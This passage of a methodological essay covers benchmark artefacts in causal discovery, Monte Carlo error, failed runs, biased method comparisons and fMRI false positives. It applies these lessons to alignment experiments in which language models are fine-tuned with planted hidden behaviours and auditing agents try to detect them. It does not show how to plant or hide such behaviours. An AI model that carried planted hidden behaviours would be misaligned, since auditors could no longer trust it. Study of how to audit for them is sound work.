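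Standardised data still carries traces of how it was constructed, because rescaling leaves correlations unchanged. In the chain, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.83, and X₂ and X₃ a correlation of 0.94, because noise makes up a smaller share of each successive variable. Reisach and colleagues show that guessing that a chain runs in the direction of rising correlations beats chance on standardised data. In later work they described a more general pattern, R²-sortability, where R² is the share of a variable's variance that all the other variables together can predict. In the chain, R² is 0.69 for X₁, 0.91 for X₂ and 0.88 for X₃, so sorting by R² puts two of the three pairs in the right order.

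### Repairs and their side effects

These patterns come from the way the data is generated, so several groups have changed the generator. In *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) measured which patterns remained after four such changes and proposed a fifth, UUMC. Variance or R² that tends to fall along the causal order reveals that order just as a rising pattern does.

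| Repair | Variance pattern | R² pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Scale each variable as if its causes were independent | Weaker, but reversed on average | Reversed on average |
| Make every effect half signal and half noise | None | Reversed, as strong as the original |
| Standardise each variable before generating its effects (iSCM) | None | Slightly reversed, more so in dense graphs |
| Sample evenly from all correlation matrices that fit the graph (DAG Onion) | Strongly reversed | Mild, with a direction that depends on density |
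| UUMC | None on average | Mildly reversed |

In the chain, iSCM rescales X₂ to variance 1 before generating X₃, so both correlations are 0.83 and no longer reveal the direction.

UUMC gives every variable a variance of 1 and lets noise make up any share of it. Apart from a common scaling, the distribution of a variable's weights and noise depends only on how many direct causes it has. Herman and colleagues argue that variance should not depend on a variable's place in the graph, because the modeller chooses how far back the graph goes. If someone leaves X₁ out of the chain, X₂ still has a variance of 3.25, but a standard generator would give it a variance of 1 because it now comes first. They still expect real systems to show a mildly reversed R² pattern, because several effects of one cause act like repeated measurements and can predict it very accurately, whereas an effect's own noise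 limits how well its causes can predict it.

The choice of repair also affects the results. NOTEARS scored highest on the standard data, but its score fell sharply under all five repairs. BOSS, an algorithm that searches over possible orderings of the variables, scored highest on the data without varsortability, but its score was notably lower under UUMC than under the other repairs.

Andrews and Kummerfeld (2024), in *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery*, propose the DAG Onion method as a universal benchmark because it has no settings that researchers could adjust to favour an algorithm. They accept that its data may not resemble real data such as brain scans or climate records. They also say that the method makes varsortability impossible, since a correlation matrix describes variables of equal variance. This claim conflicts with the strong reversed pattern that Herman and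 colleagues measured, so anyone who uses the method should check the variances in the data it produces.

Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, doubt that any generator can be neutral. "Eliminating one artifact installs another", they write. For example, iSCM restricts the weights to a smaller range, where some real causal links are more likely to leave almost no statistical trace. They conjecture that every generator favours some algorithms, and show that even the choice of graph can favour one algorithm over another. The algorithm FLOP is designed to leave an arrow undirected when the data could fit either direction, so they picked those directions at random to score it. FLOP beat another algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, on random graphs with 50 variables, where few arrows were ambiguous, even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions.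 DirectLiNGAM did better than FLOP on a 50-variable chain, where every arrow was ambiguous.

Whether a pattern is an artefact depends on the target setting. Kugler and colleagues cite evidence that sortability occurs in some real data, where it is legitimate for an algorithm to exploit it. They recommend that researchers present the choices behind a benchmark as assumptions, which users can compare with their own data. This advice is sound even if their conjecture is false, because repairing a benchmark doesn't reveal what a user's own data look like.

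### Checks to run before trusting a benchmark

*Composable Causality* tests its time-series benchmark for artefacts in three ways that other builders can copy. It measures success by the F1 score, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows the algorithm finds. A perfect score is 1.

**One check is to run a trivial baseline that uses only the suspected artefact.** In this case, the baseline sorts variables by variance and then runs a regression. A control runs the same regression with the variables in random order. DYNOTEARS is a version of NOTEARS for time series.

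| Method | F1 on raw data | F1 on standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sort by variance, then regress | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order, then regress | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The control scores as high as 0.79 because many arrows run from earlier to later times, which settles their direction. On raw data, DYNOTEARS beats the control by 0.20, and sorting by variance alone beats it by 0.14. A high score on the raw benchmark is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning, although this doesn't prove that DYNOTEARS relies on variance. A larger benchmark would not have solved the problem; in a separate set of graphs, the sorting baseline's score on raw data rose from about 0.7 with 8 variables to over 0.9 with 32, because longer paths spread the variances further apart. For language models with planted behaviours, a similar baseline would use only the traces left by fine-tuning.

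**Rescaling the data** leaves the true graph unchanged, so a method that uses only causal information should score the same before and after. When the data was standardised, DYNOTEARS lost 0.17, while methods that ignore scale lost nothing. Poor settings can produce a similar change, so it is worth retuning the method after rescaling. Here, retuning recovered less than 0.01. But on another dataset, DYNOTEARS with its default settings found no arrows in the raw data and scored 0.49 after standardising, because its penalty for adding arrows was too large for such small signals. Rescaling also can't detect patterns that survive it, such as the rising correlations in the chain.

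**A second generator, written by someone else, can reveal assumptions that the first one shares with the methods under test.** *Composable Causality* uses an older generator, TimeGraph, whose equations contain sines, cosines, squares and cubes. On TimeGraph's data with a seasonal cycle, DYNOTEARS scored only 0.21 and the random-order control scored 0.10. The check is not fully independent, because Ferdous and Gani, who wrote *Composable Causality*, also helped write TimeGraph.

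They attribute the low score to the equations. DYNOTEARS looks for linear relations, and a variable that is symmetric around zero has no correlation with its own square. But the seasonal cycle probably contributed too. On their original linear benchmark, adding a seasonal cycle without changing the equations lowered the standardised score of DYNOTEARS from 0.82 to 0.46. The two generators also use different graphs, so comparing them can't show how much of the drop each difference caused. Separating the effects of the equations and the cycle would take a factorial design that crosses equation type with the presence of a cycle on the same graphs.

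## Choosing methods and measures, and reporting the result

Even with good test data, a comparison of methods can be unfair. Researchers still have to define the estimand, choose and tune the methods, decide how to score them and report the results. Any of these choices can change which method appears best.

### Estimands and competitors

Two methods can disagree because they estimate different quantities. Suppose a trial has equal numbers of mildly and severely ill patients. Without the drug, 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones recover. The drug multiplies the odds of recovery by 4 in each group, raising these rates to 94% and 50%. Over all patients, recovery rises from 50% to 72%, so the odds rise from 1 to about 2.6. An analysis that adjusts for severity estimates an odds ratio of 4, one that ignores severity estimates 2.6, and both are right. A researcher who treated 4 as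 the true value for both would wrongly call the second one biased.

Morris and colleagues suggest converting the adjusted result into an odds ratio for the whole population before comparing the two. Alternatively, the researcher can test only whether the drug has any effect, since both ratios equal 1 if it has none. The program that generates the data may not contain a true value like 2.6, but the researcher can estimate it well from one very large simulated dataset.

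When researchers fine-tune a model to plant a behaviour, the model may learn a weaker version of it or a different behaviour. They therefore need to say whether the intended behaviour or the learned one counts as the right answer.

The comparison should include the serious contenders and any flawed method that many people still use. Morris and colleagues recommend adding a method with known properties to check the code. For example, the sample mean is unbiased on symmetric data, so a clear bias there would mean the code contains an error.

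Unequal tuning is harder to notice. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, point out that researchers tend to look for a bug when their own method does badly, but accept a bad result from a competitor. Settings matter even when nobody has a favourite. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, found two papers that both used a clustering method called SNF as a competitor. SNF was limited to 10 iterations and 5 clusters in one paper, and to 30 iterations and 15 clusters in the other. The two versions scored quite differently, though neither was consistently better. A reasonable rule is to try the same number of settings for every method and to choose among them using information that a real user would have.

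### Performance measures

Bias and mean squared error measure error in the estimates themselves. Many methods also report a 95% confidence interval for each estimate, a range that should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval actually contains the true value.

Every such score is an estimate because the researcher runs only a finite number of repetitions. The Monte Carlo standard error measures the resulting uncertainty. In the table, n is the number of repetitions, θ̄ is the average of the estimates θ̂ᵢ, and p is the coverage.

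| Measure | Calculation | Monte Carlo standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | θ̄ − θ | s / √n |
| Empirical standard error, s | √( Σ(θ̂ᵢ − θ̄)² / (n − 1) ) | s / √(2(n − 1)), if the estimates are roughly normal |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Σ(θ̂ᵢ − θ)² / n | √( Σ[(θ̂ᵢ − θ)² − MSE]² / (n(n − 1)) ) |
| Coverage, p | Share of intervals that contain θ | √( p(1 − p) / n ) |

None of these measures is enough alone. Halving every estimate also halves the empirical standard error, but it doesn't make the method better. Mean squared error combines squared bias and variance, and their balance depends on the size of the dataset because more data reduce the variance but may leave the bias unchanged. In a hypothetical example from Morris and colleagues, a precise but biased method has a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one below 60 observations and a higher one above 60. They therefore advise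 testing several sample sizes.

A biased method can still have good coverage. Morris and colleagues simulated a trial with 500 patients and analysed it with three survival models, one of which assumes that the risk of death stays constant over time. When the risk rose instead, this model underestimated the treatment's effect by about 10%, yet its 95% intervals contained the true effect 96% of the time. Its estimates of uncertainty were 11.5% too high, which widened the intervals enough to make up for the bias.

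For methods that give a yes-or-no answer, the corresponding measures are power (how often the method detects a real effect) and the false positive rate. An auditing tool that flags every model as hiding something will catch every planted behaviour, so its success rate means little without results from models with no planted behaviour.

*Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* recommends using several measures because a method is seldom best on all of them. But using more measures also gives authors more chances to find one on which their method wins. They can avoid most of that risk, and still use several measures, by naming the main one in advance.

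### When a method returns no answer

Some runs produce no result to score, for instance because an algorithm does not converge (settle on an answer). These failures tend to occur on hard datasets, so leaving them out can make the method that failed look better than it is.

Suppose methods A and B each analyse 100 datasets, 80 easy and 20 hard. Both have an average error of 1 on the easy ones. On the hard ones, B has an average error of 4 and A fails to converge. When A fails, an analyst would probably use a simpler method instead, which here has an error of 6.

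| Treatment of A's 20 failures | Average error of A | Average error of B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them for A only | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Drop those datasets for both methods | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Use the simpler model in place of A | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The same runs can therefore show A winning, a tie or B winning. The middle row compares the methods only where both work. The last row is the most useful to someone choosing a method for real data, although it scores A with a fallback rather than A alone.

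A well-known rule of thumb is that logistic regression needs at least ten events, such as deaths, for each variable in the model. The rule comes from a 1996 simulation study with more than 8,000 citations. According to Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*, later research showed that the study's findings depended on how it handled runs that did not converge. In those runs, the variables perfectly separated patients with events from those without, which happens more often when events are few.

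Pawel and colleagues reviewed 482 simulation studies from four journals and found that 23% mentioned failed runs, 19% gave their frequency and 14% explained how they handled them. Among the 81 studies that gave some account of the handling, the most common approach was to drop the failed runs for the affected method only, as in the first row above. Most of the 81 gave no clear reason for their choice.

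Morris and colleagues advise saving the state of the random-number generator at the start of each repetition. If repetition 4,120 of 5,000 fails, the researcher can then recreate that dataset and find out why.

### How many repetitions to run

The standard error of coverage follows from a short calculation. Each repetition scores 1 if the interval contains the true value, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. Such a score has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

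standard error of coverage = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With true coverage p = 0.95 and 1,000 repetitions, the standard error of the estimated coverage is √(0.0475/1,000) = 0.0069. A method with exactly 95% coverage could easily score anywhere between 93.6% and 96.4%. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 requires 0.0475/0.005² = 1,900 repetitions. The number required is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 10,000.

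Comparisons need fewer repetitions if the methods analyse the same datasets. Suppose method A succeeds on 60% of 1,000 datasets and method B on 55%. If each method had its own 1,000 datasets, the standard error of the 5-point difference would be 2.2 points. If they share the datasets, and A alone succeeds on 7% of them and B alone on 2%, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, because datasets that are easy or hard for both methods no longer add noise.

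The formula assumes independent repetitions, which alignment experiments often lack. In *AuditBench*, each set of tools is run 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of 896 runs. At a success rate of 50%, the formula with n = 896 gives a standard error of 1.7 points. But if the agent always succeeded on half of the models and never on the others, repeated runs on a model would add no information about how the agent would do on new models. The right n would then be 56, which gives a standard error of 6.7 points. If the four variants of each behaviour were also equally easy to detect, n would be 14 and the standard error 13 points. The true standard error is presumably between these extremes, and researchers can estimate it by treating the model or the behaviour as the unit of analysis.

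### What published simulation studies report

Morris and colleagues used the same formula to plan their review of *Statistics in Medicine*. They drew 100 articles at random from the 199 in the 2015 volume that included a simulation study. A sample of 100 keeps the standard error of any percentage to 5 points or less. The three of them divided up the articles and swapped any that the assigned reader had co-written. Morris also reread five from each colleague's share to check that their assessments agreed.

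| What the article reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo standard errors | 7 of 100 |
| A reason for the number of repetitions | 4 of 87 |
| How often the methods converged | 12 of 85 |
| What the estimand was | 51 of 64 |
| The parameter values used to generate the data | 91 of 97 |

The denominators differ because some items did not apply to some studies or were unclear from the article. Most authors described their data well but said little about the uncertainty of their results. Only one of the four justifications for the number of repetitions was an explicit derivation of the standard error, and another was mainly about keeping computing time reasonable.

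Code could fill some of these gaps, but Pawel and colleagues found it for only 47% of the 482 studies they examined, and they did not check whether it ran.

### An invented method that appeared to win

When reporting is incomplete, researchers can also make favourable choices that readers cannot see. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023) invented a method they expected to have no advantage, then made it look like an improvement to show how much difference such choices can make.

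The method, AINET, predicts a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a patient will develop a disease. It modifies the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the coefficients of its variables towards zero to avoid fitting noise. AINET first uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to measure how important each variable is. It then shrinks the important variables less by giving variable j the penalty weight

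wⱼ = 1 − (importance of variable j / total importance of all variables)

With 50 variables, AINET treats most of them almost exactly as the ordinary elastic net does, because the importance shares add up to 1 and the average weight is therefore 0.98.

Pawel, Kook and Reeve preregistered the study by publishing a time-stamped plan before running it. The plan covered every combination of four sample sizes (100 to 5,000), four ratios of events to variables, four levels of correlation between variables and three disease frequencies. They removed combinations with fewer than 2 or more than 100 variables, which left 128 scenarios. The competing methods were logistic regression, the elastic net, an existing variant of it (the adaptive elastic net) and the random forest. The main measure was the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome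 (1 or 0), calculated on 10,000 new cases per repetition.

A pilot run suggested that 2,000 repetitions per scenario would keep the Monte Carlo standard error to 0.0001. That calculation treats all the predictions as independent, but the 10,000 in each repetition come from one fitted model, so the true error is probably larger.

AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net. It also showed no systematic advantage over logistic regression or the random forest, and the only competitor it beat consistently was the adaptive elastic net. They then made three changes:

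1. **They changed the data.** They made most variables irrelevant to the outcome and added a non-linear effect. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were few events per variable.
2. **They dropped a competitor.** AINET was still hardly better than the elastic net, so they removed the elastic net. As a possible excuse, they noted that the remaining competitors already included one simpler method, one more flexible method and one of similar flexibility.
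3. **They reported selectively.** They showed only the scenarios with few events per variable, where AINET looked best. An author could justify this by the journal's length limit, or by presenting AINET as a method designed for such data.

Dropping the elastic net was the most misleading change. AINET is an elastic net with weights from a random forest, so only a comparison with a plain elastic net shows directly whether the weights help. A peer reviewer might have asked for that comparison, but without the plan, no reviewer could have known that the data had changed.

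The paper lists 20 questionable practices, including switching the main measure after seeing the results, and trying out random seeds or adding repetitions until the favoured method wins. Adding repetitions until the standard error is small enough is legitimate, since that rule doesn't depend on which method is ahead. Changing the data to learn how a method behaves can also be legitimate, provided researchers report the unfavourable versions too.

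Pawel, Kook and Reeve think few researchers do any of this on purpose. Their experiment is what Sugden would call an exhibit, because it shows that ordinary-looking choices can make a method falsely appear best but doesn't measure how often they do.

### How new methods fare in other people's tests

Buchka and colleagues estimated the size of the problem for methods that process data on DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA). They looked for pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in a later paper by people who had developed neither. The introducing papers ranked the newer method higher in 18 of 19 comparisons (95%), and the later papers did so in 64%.

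If new methods were no better than old ones, the later figure should be about 50%, so the progress seems to have been partly real but considerably exaggerated. The survey was not systematic, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were which. It also counted only wins and losses, not how large they were.

Nießl and colleagues investigated the causes by swapping study designs. They took two pairs of papers, each pair proposing two methods for the same task, and tested each method with the data, competitors and measures from the other paper in its pair. Three of the four methods did worse. One of them, SFMEB, identifies genes whose activity differs between two groups. It came first in 13 of the 15 simulated settings in its own paper, but last in 17 of the 24 settings in the other paper.

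The data made the most difference, even when the datasets seemed the same. PINSPlus, which sorts cancer patients into subtypes, was clearly the best method on the 34 datasets in its own paper. On the other paper's ten datasets, it was among the worst at finding subtypes that differed in survival. Those ten cancers were all among the original 34 and came from the same source, but the two teams had prepared the data differently.

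Self-serving choices are only one explanation. Nießl and colleagues were less expert with each method than its inventors and may have chosen worse settings. Some methods also had strengths that the other paper's design didn't test. SFMEB, for instance, needs no normalisation, a preparatory step that can go wrong on uneven data. It had little chance to benefit from this on the other paper's data. A poor result on someone else's benchmark may therefore mean that the method is weak, that someone used it badly or that it was built for another purpose.

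### Remedies and their costs

A preregistered protocol would have exposed all three changes to the AINET study. Preregistration takes extra work, and researchers may hesitate to commit to a protocol before they know what can go wrong. Pawel, Kook and Reeve recommend disclosing a pilot study and publishing dated amendments, as clinical trials do.

They also doubt how much preregistration can achieve here. A clinical trial takes years, but a researcher can run a simulation many times, find the desired result and only then register the plan. Researchers can also plan a favourable design from the start, as Nießl and colleagues note. Morris and colleagues reply that researchers who write a protocol must at least justify their choices. Preregistration should be more useful in alignment experiments that involve training dozens of models, because running them secretly beforehand is expensive, and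 less useful where the models already exist and only the evaluation is new.

Blinded analysis, a standard practice in particle physics, helps prevent bias in the decisions that researchers have to make after the runs. They can shuffle the names of the methods and restore them only when the analysis is final, or have one team generate the data and another analyse them. Shuffling the names takes little effort, but researchers may easily recognise a method that has a distinctive pattern of errors. It also doesn't correct for data that favoured one method from the start.

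A comparison is neutral when the people running it have no method of their own among those compared and know all the methods about equally well. Equal familiarity is hard to achieve. One solution is to involve the inventors of every method, as three groups with rival methods for incomplete data did in a joint study. But most users are not experts, so results from non-experts may better predict what those users will get.

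Even neutral researchers make analysis choices that can change which method ranks first. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer survival on 18 real datasets. It covered 288 defensible analyses, combining nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways of filling in failed runs and four ways of averaging. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one analysis, and four more came second. The remaining method, a baseline that ignores all information about the individual patient, got as high as third. The performance measure and the selection of datasets affected the rankings most. Neutral researchers have less reason to pick a convenient analysis, but readers still need to see whether the ranking holds under other reasonable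 choices.

*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2026) proposes that different people create the data and the methods. A field first collects its existing data-generating mechanisms, methods and measures in a public benchmark. Anyone with a new method then runs it on the stored data and compares its results with the stored ones. Anyone with a new data-generating mechanism submits it separately and runs the existing methods on it.

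The prototype benchmark by Bartoš and colleagues covers methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of studies with significant results to get published more often. It uses four sets of data-generating mechanisms from earlier studies. When they added p-uniform\*, a recent method, it did well on two of the sets and behaved erratically on the other two, apparently because some datasets contained few or no non-significant results. Its developers had already noted this weakness, but users can see from the benchmark where to expect it.

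Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge several problems:

- Developers may tune their methods to the overall ranking, and contributors can shift it by adding many similar scenarios.
- Some methods are expensive to run on every dataset.
- Someone has to maintain the benchmark, and the maintainers may not be impartial.
- Dropping every dataset on which any method fails becomes unworkable, because each new method may fail on different ones.
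- The results still depend on the scenarios that people chose to include.

The prototype also shows that separating data from methods isn't quite enough. Bartoš discloses that he co-wrote one of the competing methods, RoBMA, and that other researchers developed all the data. But he and his colleagues added new performance measures, and RoBMA was the only method to stand out on one of them. That measure may well be good, but it would be safer if people with no competing method also chose the measures.

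A shared benchmark can also spread an artefact, such as the variance pattern in simulated data for causal discovery. Separating the roles removes a motive for choosing convenient data, but someone still has to check the data for such patterns and compare them with real cases.

### A reporting checklist for alignment experiments

- **Aim:** State the claim that should carry over and the real models it concerns.
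- **Data-generating mechanism:** Publish the training data and settings behind each test model. Say how many models you trained separately, and include some with nothing planted.
- **Estimand:** Say whether the right answer is the behaviour you intended or the one the model shows, and how you confirmed that the model shows it.
- **Methods:** Include a simple baseline. Give every method the same budget for tuning, and say who tuned it and whether they could see the ground truth.
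- **Performance measures:** Name the main measure before the runs. Report false alarms as well as successes, and how often an AI judge agrees with human judges.
- **Failed runs:** Count crashes, time-outs, refusals and unusable answers for each method, and show whether the ranking changes if you treat them differently.
- **Repetitions:** Give the number of models and the number of runs per model separately. Calculate standard errors with the model or behaviour as the unit if the claim extends to new ones.
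- **Changes:** Publish a dated plan, and list every scenario, method and measure that you added or dropped afterwards, with the reason.
- **Materials:** Release the code, random seeds and result of every run, or explain what you have to withhold.

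## Checking simulated results against real data

A fair, well-reported simulation can still give the wrong answer about real data. The surest way to find out whether it does is to compare its results with real ones, as researchers have done in medicine, neuroscience, economics and robotics. Their findings are mostly discouraging, though in robotics the comparison exposed a fault that the researchers could fix.

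### Ten events per variable

Simulations by Peduzzi and colleagues in 1996 gave rise to the rule of ten events per variable in logistic regression. They concluded that no major problem occurred above that level. In later simulations, Vittinghoff and McCulloch (2007) found severe problems mainly between two and four events per variable and thought the rule too cautious, while Courvoisier and colleagues (2011) still found substantial problems above ten.

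To find out why, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 datasets each. They began with scenarios in which the variables almost never perfectly separated patients with events from those without. Logistic regression exaggerated the variables' effects when events were few. The exaggeration shrank gradually as the number of events per variable increased, with no sudden improvement at ten, and a little remained even at 150. Its size also depended on the strength of the effects, the number of variables and the total number of patients. In one set of scenarios with six to ten events per variable, the exaggeration averaged 8% but reached 31% in the worst case. The three earlier studies had used different values for these factors, which could easily have led them to different thresholds.

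They had also handled separated datasets poorly. In such a dataset, the best-fitting coefficient is infinite, and the software either reports a failure or stops at an arbitrary large number. To see how much this matters, van Smeden and colleagues simulated datasets of eight people, four of whom had the event. The true coefficient was 1.39, so the odds of the event quadruple with each one-unit increase in the variable.

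| Rule for discarding a dataset | Share discarded | Bias of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated odds ratio beyond 50 in either direction | 16.6% | 0.19 |
| Direct check for separation | 8.1% | 0.57 |
| Software reports non-convergence (default settings) | 5.1% | 1.67 |
| Same, with a looser criterion for convergence | 0.3% | 17.5 |
| Same, with a stricter criterion and more steps allowed | 0.09% | 41.3 |

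Discarding these datasets and keeping them both cause problems. Discarding them removes the cases with the strongest apparent effects, which makes the bias look too small. In another scenario, with six or eight events for one variable, discarding them even made logistic regression appear to underestimate effects. Keeping them lets a few arbitrary numbers dominate the average. Firth's correction, a modified version of logistic regression, always gives a finite estimate, and its bias in the eight-person scenario was only 0.01 with no datasets discarded. But van Smeden and colleagues acknowledge that we can learn little from its success about ordinary logistic regression, which most people use.

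In this case, further simulations were enough to expose the problem. Real data supported the same conclusion for a related method, Cox regression, which models the time until an event. In *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016) resampled more than 2 million patient records and concluded that the sample size needed is "not simply related to events per variable".

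Clinical researchers still use the rule of ten events per variable. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* planned for ten patients per variable instead of ten events. Only 18 patients had the outcome, which left about three events for each of the six variables, so the researchers call their model exploratory. In *Nutritional risk and cancer pain as determinants of radiotherapy-induced severe lymphocytopenia*, the final model had 13.7 events per variable, which met the rule. But the study had 97 patients, fewer than the 119 required by a newer calculation that also considers how common the event is and how well the model should predict.

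### Brain scans with nothing to find

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks activity in many thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. To find clusters of active voxels, researchers often keep every voxel that passes a first threshold, such as p = 0.01, join neighbouring ones, and accept any cluster larger than chance would normally produce. This method should find at least one false cluster somewhere in the brain in only 5% of analyses.

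The size of chance clusters depends on how far the noise in one voxel resembles the noise in voxels nearby. The software package AFNI estimated it by simulation. It generated random normal noise, smoothed the noise to match the data and recorded the sizes of the resulting clusters. Two other packages, SPM and FSL, used formulas. All three assumed that the correlation between the noise in two voxels falls with their distance r along a bell curve:

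f(r) = exp(−r² / 2b²)

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) point out in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* that researchers had mainly validated these methods on simulated data, probably because scans are expensive. If a simulation draws its noise from the same bell curve that the method assumes, it cannot show whether that assumption is wrong.

Eklund and colleagues used real noise instead. They took public scans of healthy people resting in the scanner, pretended the people had performed a task at certain times, and ran ordinary group analyses. Since there had been no task, any cluster the software linked to it was a false positive. They repeated this with 1,000 random groups for each combination of settings, and the final paper, *Cluster failure* (2016), covers 3 million analyses.

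Tests of single voxels kept false positives below 5%, but tests of clusters often did not. *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that most conventional methods had false-positive rates of 15–40% when the initial threshold was 0.01, and 5–15% when it was the stricter 0.001. The highest rate in any single result was 70%.

The main cause seems to be that real noise stays correlated over longer distances than the bell curve allows. Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, found that a mixture of two curves fits it well:

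h(r) = a exp(−r² / 2b²) + (1 − a) exp(−r / c)

With illustrative values of a = 0.5, b = 4 mm and c = 10 mm, noise in voxels 12 mm apart has a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.01 under the bell curve alone. Distant voxels therefore pass the threshold together more often, so chance produces larger clusters than the software allowed for. A stricter first threshold leaves smaller clusters, which are less affected by correlation between distant voxels.

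Cox and colleagues accepted this criticism and changed AFNI's noise model. They also added a permutation test, which shuffles the groups or flips signs in the data to learn how large chance clusters get, without assuming any curve. The new noise model lowered the false-positive rates, though many stayed above 5%. But they objected to how Eklund and colleagues had presented the results, because the 70% was the highest of more than 3,000 results and did not come from AFNI. In a letter, *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), they noted that the permutation test that Eklund and colleagues favoured had reached 40% in one case. They also reran the analyses with and without a 15-year-old bug in AFNI that Eklund and colleagues had discovered. The bug added 3–5 percentage points at the lenient threshold of 0.01 and 1–2 at 0.001, so at the lenient threshold the wrong curve raised the false-positive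 rate much more than the bug did.

Flandin and Friston, two of SPM's developers, replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the cluster tests fail only with a lenient first threshold, and that this was already well known. But Nichols had noted in *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016) that false-positive rates were also almost always above 5% with a stricter first threshold of 0.001.

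Other critics questioned the ground truth. Everyone in an analysis had the same pretend task times, so a "false" cluster might reflect something people really did at those moments. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, gave each person different times, and the false-positive rates did not fall. But even the permutation test produced too many false positives in some analyses, especially on scans from Oulu, Finland. The Oulu rate fell to 5% only after the researchers switched to a two-sided test and used a filter, trained on Oulu scans, to remove noise that probably came from breathing and heartbeat. Researchers who use real data as a case with nothing to find are assuming that nothing is there, whereas in a simulation they would know it.

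The paper's claim about its own consequences also needed correcting. It had originally questioned the validity of "some 40,000 fMRI studies", a figure for the entire literature. Nichols later made a rough estimate of how many papers had used the worst setting. He assumed that 80% contained original data, that 59% of those corrected for multiple testing, that 79% of those tested clusters, and that 24% of those used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser:

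40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The journal initially declined to publish a correction but later agreed, and the sentence now refers to "a number of fMRI studies". Nichols adds that many of the 3,600 may still have reached the right conclusion, since a strong effect would also pass a stricter test.

### Simulations tailored to one dataset

The brain-imaging packages applied one noise model to every dataset. An alternative is to build a simulation that resembles each dataset. Some economists have suggested doing this to choose among the many estimators of a treatment's effect. The researcher simulates data like their own, with a known effect, and picks the estimator that recovers that effect best.

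Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2019), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, tested two versions of this idea. In the placebo version, the researcher takes only untreated people and labels some of them as treated, using a model of who received the real treatment, so the true effect is zero. In the structured version, the researcher fits a distribution to each variable in turn and draws new people from the fitted distributions.

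Advani and colleagues used a work-experience programme for disadvantaged Americans in the 1970s as their test case. The programme assigned places at random, so comparing participants with the control group shows that it raised later earnings by $1,794. Following LaLonde's 1986 study, they replaced the control group with people from a national survey, who differed from the participants in many ways. From 185 participants and 7,660 survey respondents, they drew 1,000 samples of 2,000 people. They applied seven estimators to every sample and measured how far each tended to miss $1,794. They then ran both kinds of simulation on every sample to see which estimator each would have led a researcher to choose.

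In the table below, the excess is how much worse, on average, the chosen estimator was than the best one. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). The bootstrap resamples the original dataset.

| Way of choosing | Excess absolute bias | Tau for bias | Excess mean squared error | Tau for squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo simulation | 3,067% | −0.21 | 18% | 0.60 |
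| Structured simulation | 3,766% | −0.37 | 16% | 0.64 |
| Bootstrap | 1,000% | 0.02 | 8% | 0.83 |
| Random choice | 1,184% | 0 | 142% | 0 |

The percentages for bias are so large because the best estimator had a bias of only $16. Estimators chosen using the simulations had an average bias of roughly $500 to $600, compared with about $200 for a random choice. For mean squared error, both simulations did far better than chance. In these data, this error was mostly variance, which the simulations reproduced well. The bootstrap did better still and required fewer decisions from the researcher.

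Using a simulation to choose between estimators can be worse than choosing at random if the simulation leaves out whatever biases one of them. Suppose a programme adds $1,000 to the earnings of 20-year-olds and $3,000 to those of 40-year-olds. A regression that assumes the same benefit for everyone can give a biased estimate of the average benefit to participants. In the placebo data, however, the benefit is zero at every age, so the assumption holds and the regression looks excellent. When Advani and colleagues simulated a case like this with two estimators, using the placebo version led to the better choice 2.3% of the time and using the structured version 0.2%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

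The $1,794 is itself an estimate, so Advani and colleagues repeated the test with a true effect of exactly zero. Their "treated" group consisted of people whom the programme had randomly turned away. Both simulations again did worse than random on bias and better on squared error. In a third test, they constructed the data so that the recorded variables captured every relevant difference between the groups, as all seven estimators assume. The simulations were still slightly worse than random on bias, and the bootstrap no longer had an advantage. All three tests use data from a single programme, so the size of the failure may not be typical. But they show that a simulation can resemble a dataset in most respects and still omit the feature that determines which estimator is best. Advani and colleagues advise researchers to apply several estimators and see how much the answers differ.

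### Rankings on semi-simulated and real data

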